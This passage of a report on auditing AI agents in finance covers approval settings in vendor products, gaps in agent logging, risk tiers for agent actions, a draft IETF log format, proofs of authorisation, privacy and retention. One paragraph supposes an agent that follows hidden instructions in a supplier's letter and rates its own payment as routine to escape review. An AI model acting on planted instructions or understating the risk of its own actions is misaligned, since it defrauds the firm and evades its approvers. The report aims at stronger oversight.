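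A Creatio policy can also run in "Observe" mode, which lists the calls the policy would have intercepted but doesn't pause the agent. Creatio recommends starting in this mode and switching to "Enforce" once the policy covers the right tools. A policy left in "Observe" looks like a preventive control but stops nothing, so an auditor needs to know which mode was active when the action occurred.

| Product | What the agent does unasked | What needs approval | Can the requester approve? |
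|---|---|---|---|
| Business Central Payables Agent | Reads invoices, matches suppliers, saves drafts | New suppliers and the step from draft to purchase invoice, always | Microsoft states no rule against it |
| Copilot Studio | Uses its tools, by default | Whatever the developer selects | Yes in the chat. In a flow, unless the firm excludes her |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Retrieves data, once the user allows the connection | Other operations, unless a developer changes this | Yes, she is the one Copilot asks |
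| Creatio | Uses tools that no enforced policy covers | Tools that an enforced policy covers | Yes, under self-confirmation |

The pattern is reasonable, because the vendor of a narrow product knows which steps are risky and can fix the approvals in advance, while the vendor of a general tool does not know what customers will connect to it. But someone at the customer then has to decide which steps need approval, and the people who build agents are often not the people who answer to the auditor.

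### What the logs contain

Microsoft says that the Payables Agent works under its own user identity and that a timeline shows each step, from receiving the email to creating the draft. Microsoft keeps the prompts and responses for only 20 days, and only its staff can see them, in answer to a support request. An auditor testing a September invoice in November will find the timeline useful, but the prompts, which COSO lists as evidence, will have been deleted.

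In Copilot Studio, Microsoft logs changes to an agent, such as publishing it, sharing it or changing how users sign in. For each conversation it logs the time, the user and an identifier for the transcript, and stores the text separately. Administrators can choose to keep that text for zero days. They cannot stop the collection of administrative events, but they can switch off the audit logs in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. India's rule forbids switching off the edit log in accounting software, but it does not cover the logs of a tool for building agents.

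Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reported that Copilot Studio had failed to log some administrative changes that Microsoft documents as logged, and that two kinds of change were still logged inconsistently in March.

The logs also have to link an agent to the person it worked for. Microsoft's *Secured and Governed your AI Agents* (2026) announced a preview in which agents get their own identities in Dataverse, the database behind many of its business applications. Microsoft lists "separate duties" among the benefits, meaning that an agent's activity can be told apart from a person's. Segregation of duties in the auditing sense would still require a second person.

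For its program that links agents to databases, Microsoft (2026) describes two sign-in methods under which the database log identifies the connecting account or application instead of the user who made the request. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, records both the agent and the user when its own agent acts for someone, but in different fields. A search by an employee's user ID alone will therefore miss everything the agent did for her.

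### Sorting actions by risk

If a firm has to choose which actions need approval, it needs a way to sort them. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose three levels for agents that help banks respond to security incidents:

| Level | Kind of action | What the agent needs first |
|---|---|---|
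| 1 | Reversible research, such as looking up a threat or summarising an alert | Nothing |
| 2 | Medium impact or limited confidence, such as a reversible block or a draft notice to a regulator | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Severe, hard to reverse, legally binding or affecting customers | Explicit approval by a named person, with a recorded justification |

In one example, an agent examines an email that asks for a transfer of €184,000 and probably impersonates a client. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence at 0.71. It recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. Both steps are reversible, so the case goes to level 2 and waits for an analyst.

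The scheme allows the analyst who started the agent to approve its actions, so a firm that wants independent approval at level 3 must add that rule. A more serious weakness is that the main agent picks the level, based on the action's type, severity and reversibility and the agent's own confidence. An agent that has followed hidden instructions in a supplier's letter could rate its own payment as routine, and the log would record the reasoning only after the payment had gone. Ordinary software can apply fixed rules instead. Fatouros and colleagues present their design as a proposal, with tests planned but not yet run.

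The three levels suit an office as well as a security team. Sorting ten ordinary actions by whether the firm can undo them, what legal effect they have and how much is at stake might give this result:

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Legal effect | Value at stake | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a note about a customer's call | Yes | None | None | No approval |
| Correct a typing error in a delivery note | Yes | None | Very low | No approval |
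| Pay $900 to a supplier the firm has paid for years | Not reliably | Settles a debt | $900 | No approval, within a daily limit |
| Email a payment reminder to a customer | No | Slight | Low | Countersignature |
| Merge two customer entries that look like duplicates | With difficulty | May affect records the firm must produce | Low | Countersignature |
| Post a $3,000 accrual | Yes, with a new entry | Enters the accounts | $3,000 | Countersignature |
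| Change a supplier's bank account number | Yes, but not the payments already sent | None by itself | Every later payment | Named approval |
| Pay a $48,200 invoice | Not reliably | Settles a debt | $48,200 | Named approval |
| Refuse a $15,000 loan | Partly, by reconsidering | The applicant has a right to reasons | $15,000 | Named approval |
| Delete a record under legal hold | No | Possibly a crime | Could decide a lawsuit | Blocked |

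Anyone can restore the old bank account number in a few seconds, but other people or programs may use the new one before someone corrects it. To judge whether the change is reversible, the firm has to consider those uses, not just whether someone can restore the field.

A legal hold is an instruction to preserve records that may matter to a lawsuit or investigation. A supervisor's approval should not be enough to delete a record under legal hold, and the three levels do not cover actions an agent may never take. Fatouros and colleagues handle those actions with permissions that block the request before anyone has to judge it. The system that stores the record should likewise block deletion until the firm's lawyers lift the hold.

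Sorting actions by risk level makes no difference where a rule fixes the level. For example, two people must sign a drug maker's master production record, however low its risk seems. For other actions, the firm uses its own judgement to set the levels, and it should be able to show an auditor who set them.

### One log entry, field by field

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is a draft log format for agents. Raza Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual proposal, which anyone may submit, and the IETF's listing shows no endorsement. The August revision expires in February 2027.

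The approved change of bank details from the Amazon discussion shows how the format works. The clerk, Okafor, asked agent AP-7 to update a supplier's account number, and her supervisor, Brandt, called the supplier and approved the change at 14:31. The values below are invented, with long identifiers shortened:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| record_id | 3f1c9a52… | Unique number for this entry |
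| timestamp | 2026-10-06T14:31:07.412Z | Time of the approval |
| agent_id | urn:agent:ap-7.example | The agent |
| agent_version | 2.1.0 | Version of the agent's software |
| session_id | c5e8b731… | The run of work that Okafor's request started |
| action_type | decision | One of seven categories |
| action_detail | decision_type: approve; policy_ref: bank-change-v4; requested_by: employee-2207 | The decision, the firm's rule and Okafor's staff code |
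| outcome | success | The agent may proceed |
| trust_level | L2 | An outside authority issued the agent's identity |
| parent_record_id | 8a40d2e7… | The previous entry, in which the agent asked for approval |
| prev_hash | 5be07c1d… | Fingerprint of that entry, as in Spain's invoice chain |
| record_phase | pre_execution | The system wrote this entry before the change |
| model_id | model-3 | The language model |
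| input_hash | 91d4f6a0… | Fingerprint of the request and the supplier's letter |
| human_override | operator_id: employee-1184; reason: "Called supplier on number on file"; original_action: update_supplier, with a fingerprint of its values | Brandt's staff code, her reason and what the agent had proposed |
| jurisdiction | US | Country whose law applies |
| recording_component | urn:gateway:suppliers.example | The supplier system, which wrote the entry |
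| nonce | b4c07e19… | Random value that exposes a copied entry |
| signature | MEUx9k… | The supplier system's digital signature |

The first twelve fields are mandatory. The format also has optional fields, including ones for cost, sanctions checks and reasons for refusal, which do not apply here.

After the supplier system changes the number, it writes a second entry that points back to this one. Sharif added the "record_phase" field in August because a log written only after an action cannot prove that any check came first. Refused and escalated decisions must now appear in the log before execution. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the authorisation of any action that changes outside data or moves money must also appear in the log before execution.

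The format has no ordinary field for an approval, so Brandt's approval goes in the table under "human_override", which Sharif intended for interventions. In Sharif's example, an agent logs a decision to "approve" a £500 payment with a confidence of 0.97, then sends the money without any person taking part. An auditor who searched for "approve" would count the agent's decisions among the supervisors'.

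The format also has no field for the person who made the request, so "requested_by" is an addition, which the format allows. Because Sharif bans raw data from the entries, they contain only fingerprints of the old and new bank account numbers. The supplier system's own audit trail still has to show the numbers themselves.

Sharif presents the format as a way to comply with the EU AI Act, but this part of the draft needs checking. It still says the Act's logging duty starts in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it. Its checklist also presents several entries as general requirements, though Article 12 requires them only for remote biometric identification.

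Rival drafts try to fill the gaps. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes four linked kinds of record: requests and approvals, transfers of authority from a person to an agent, actions at the point where they take effect, and changes in what the agent may do. Okafor's request, Brandt's approval and the supplier system's update would share one identifier, so an auditor could follow the change from beginning to end. Kuehlewind and Birkholz would keep the log separate from the agent because, they argue, an agent that records its own actions cannot give outsiders proof that it is unable to deny later.

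Emirdag (2026) applies that argument to the firm, which can alter any log it controls, and proposes that an independent party hold the evidence. Sato (2026), in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, defines a package of records for regulators to inspect, and Vandoulas (2026), in *Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)*, includes points where an agent must wait for human approval. All are individual proposals, and the cited versions of three of them expired this autumn. A firm buying software today therefore has no agreed log format to ask for, but it can ask whether the vendor's log exports the requester, approver, model version and time of approval as separate fields.

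### Proving that each step was authorised

A log entry can state that Brandt approved a change without showing that the system would have blocked the change otherwise. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to close that gap. Before an agent starts, the firm issues a "contract" that names the person the agent works for, the permitted actions, the policy in force and the period of validity. A gateway then allows or refuses each action. Only one other component holds the credentials to change anything, and a separate recorder signs the history. Afterwards a program makes five checks:

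1. Someone with authority started the run under a contract that was valid at the time.
2. The gateway allowed every action that had an effect, and its permission covered that action.
3. Nothing changed as a result of an action that the gateway had refused.
4. Nobody has altered the records or their order.
5. The recorded settings and inputs match the ones declared for the run, so that an auditor can replay it.

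The run passes only if all five checks succeed. In the paper's example, an agent has permission to look up a share price. If it also tried to place an order, the gateway would refuse. The third check would then fail if any later step in that branch had changed a trading record.

The third check would be valuable to an auditor, because ordinary logs rarely show that a refusal worked. The overhead looks small. On a single-machine prototype, the checks added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to the running time of a batch of simultaneous tasks. A typical record of eight events was about 1.1 kilobytes. Both authors work for AlphaBitCore, the company behind the prototype. A real accounting system would have many more ways to reach the data than the prototype does.

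Like the log check for the agents that screen loan customers, the proof misses any change that bypasses the record and accepts wrong decisions made with proper authority.

### Personal data in the log

Detailed logs create privacy problems. Microsoft acknowledges that the prompts and responses it stores may include personal data, and an agent's log may also collect letters, payslips and hasty staff remarks. Under the GDPR, a firm may keep personal data only as long as needed for the purpose of processing it. People can ask the firm to erase their data, except in records the law requires it to keep. For example, a supplier who is a sole trader could not have her paid invoices deleted from the ledger, but she might be able to have a chat about her illness deleted.

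Fatouros and colleagues propose a log that stores a reference to the suspicious email in the mail system instead of a copy, so the sensitive text stays in one place under one set of access rights. The firm must then keep the email for as long as the log entry, or the reference will no longer work.

Sharif's answer is to use a fingerprint, which he says nobody can reverse to recover the data. That is true of a long letter but misleading for short, predictable values. A US Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion possibilities, and a computer can check the fingerprint of each in minutes. Sharif concedes this in his instructions on erasure, which tell firms to look for personal data "even in hashed form". A firm can make guessing impractical by mixing a long random number into the data before calculating the fingerprint. If it later destroys that number, the fingerprint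 is useless to anyone trying to guess the data.

Deleting an entry would also break the chain of fingerprints, so Sharif replaces it with a "tombstone". This keeps the entry's number, time and original fingerprint but not its contents, and adds the reason for the deletion. In the toy invoice chain, a tombstone for invoice 2 would keep the fingerprint 286, so invoice 3 would still fit, but nobody could recalculate 286 without the deleted amount. A dishonest administrator could use tombstones to hide fraud, so each one should need an independent approval, and the firm should compare the stored fingerprint with a copy held elsewhere.

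Privacy also conflicts with attribution. Sharif recommends identifying the approver by a pseudonym or a role rather than by name. A role such as "finance supervisor" would not identify the approver if five people held it, and Part 11 requires an electronic signature to show the signer's name. A staff code unique to one person, like those in the table, is a workable compromise outside drug manufacturing if the firm keeps the list of codes for as long as it keeps the log.

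### Logs too large to read

The second common complaint is the volume of entries, which is harder to review than to store. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day would fill only 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year, before compression. At ten seconds an entry, reading one day's log would take about 28 hours.

A log has to be searchable, because no reviewer should read it from top to bottom. Sharif suggests keeping two copies. Staff search one, for instance for every action refused in the past hour. A different party, such as the compliance team or an outside auditor, runs the other, which accepts new entries but no changes. Software compares the two every hour or day, and any difference signals tampering or lost data.

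Searching the log supports reviews that approvers do badly when they see one request at a time. A manager can list all changes of bank details in a month, approvals that took under five seconds, or actions that agents tried after a refusal. The searches have to match how the system records agents, as Datadog's two user fields show. Fatouros and colleagues set a useful target: someone should be able to find the cause of a failed task from the log in under five minutes. A firm could test its own log by timing how long an accountant takes to trace a false payment.

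### How long to keep each part

Businesses can keep audit logs for too long or not long enough, and vendors' default retention periods do not match the rules for business records. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) reports that Microsoft keeps audit data on changes to Copilot agents for up to 180 days, or up to 365 with its more expensive E5 licence. *Control 1.7*, a third-party guide to these logs, reports that add-on licences extend retention to as much as ten years, but that records generated by anything other than a human user have a fixed limit of one year. If Microsoft counts an agent's own identity in that group, giving the agent a separate identity would make its actions easier to attribute but shorten the time their records are kept.

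Those periods apply to Microsoft's logs, not to the ledger itself. But an American lender must keep its file on a refused loan for 25 months, a broker must keep its ledgers for six years, and an Indian company must keep its edit log for eight years. A firm that needs the log of an agent's actions as part of such a record must copy it before the vendor deletes it.

Keeping everything for eight years would be the easy answer, and a poor one under the GDPR. A better design gives each part of the log its own period:

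| Part of the log | How long a firm might keep it |
|---|---|
| Requester, agent, approver, time, old and new values | The longest period that any rule sets for the record |
| The supplier's letter and the evidence of the approver's check | The same |
| Prompts, outputs and model version behind the change | Until the audit is complete, or until nobody can still dispute the decision |
| Chat text that led to no change | A few weeks |

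The third line requires the most judgement. For a refused loan in the United States, it could mean five years, the time the applicant has to sue, while nobody will ever ask about a corrected delivery note. The firm should write the periods down in advance, because deleting prompts after a dispute has begun looks like concealment even if the schedule wasn't meant to hide anything. A legal hold must also suspend automatic deletion in all these places, including at the vendor, where a 20-day limit leaves little time to act.
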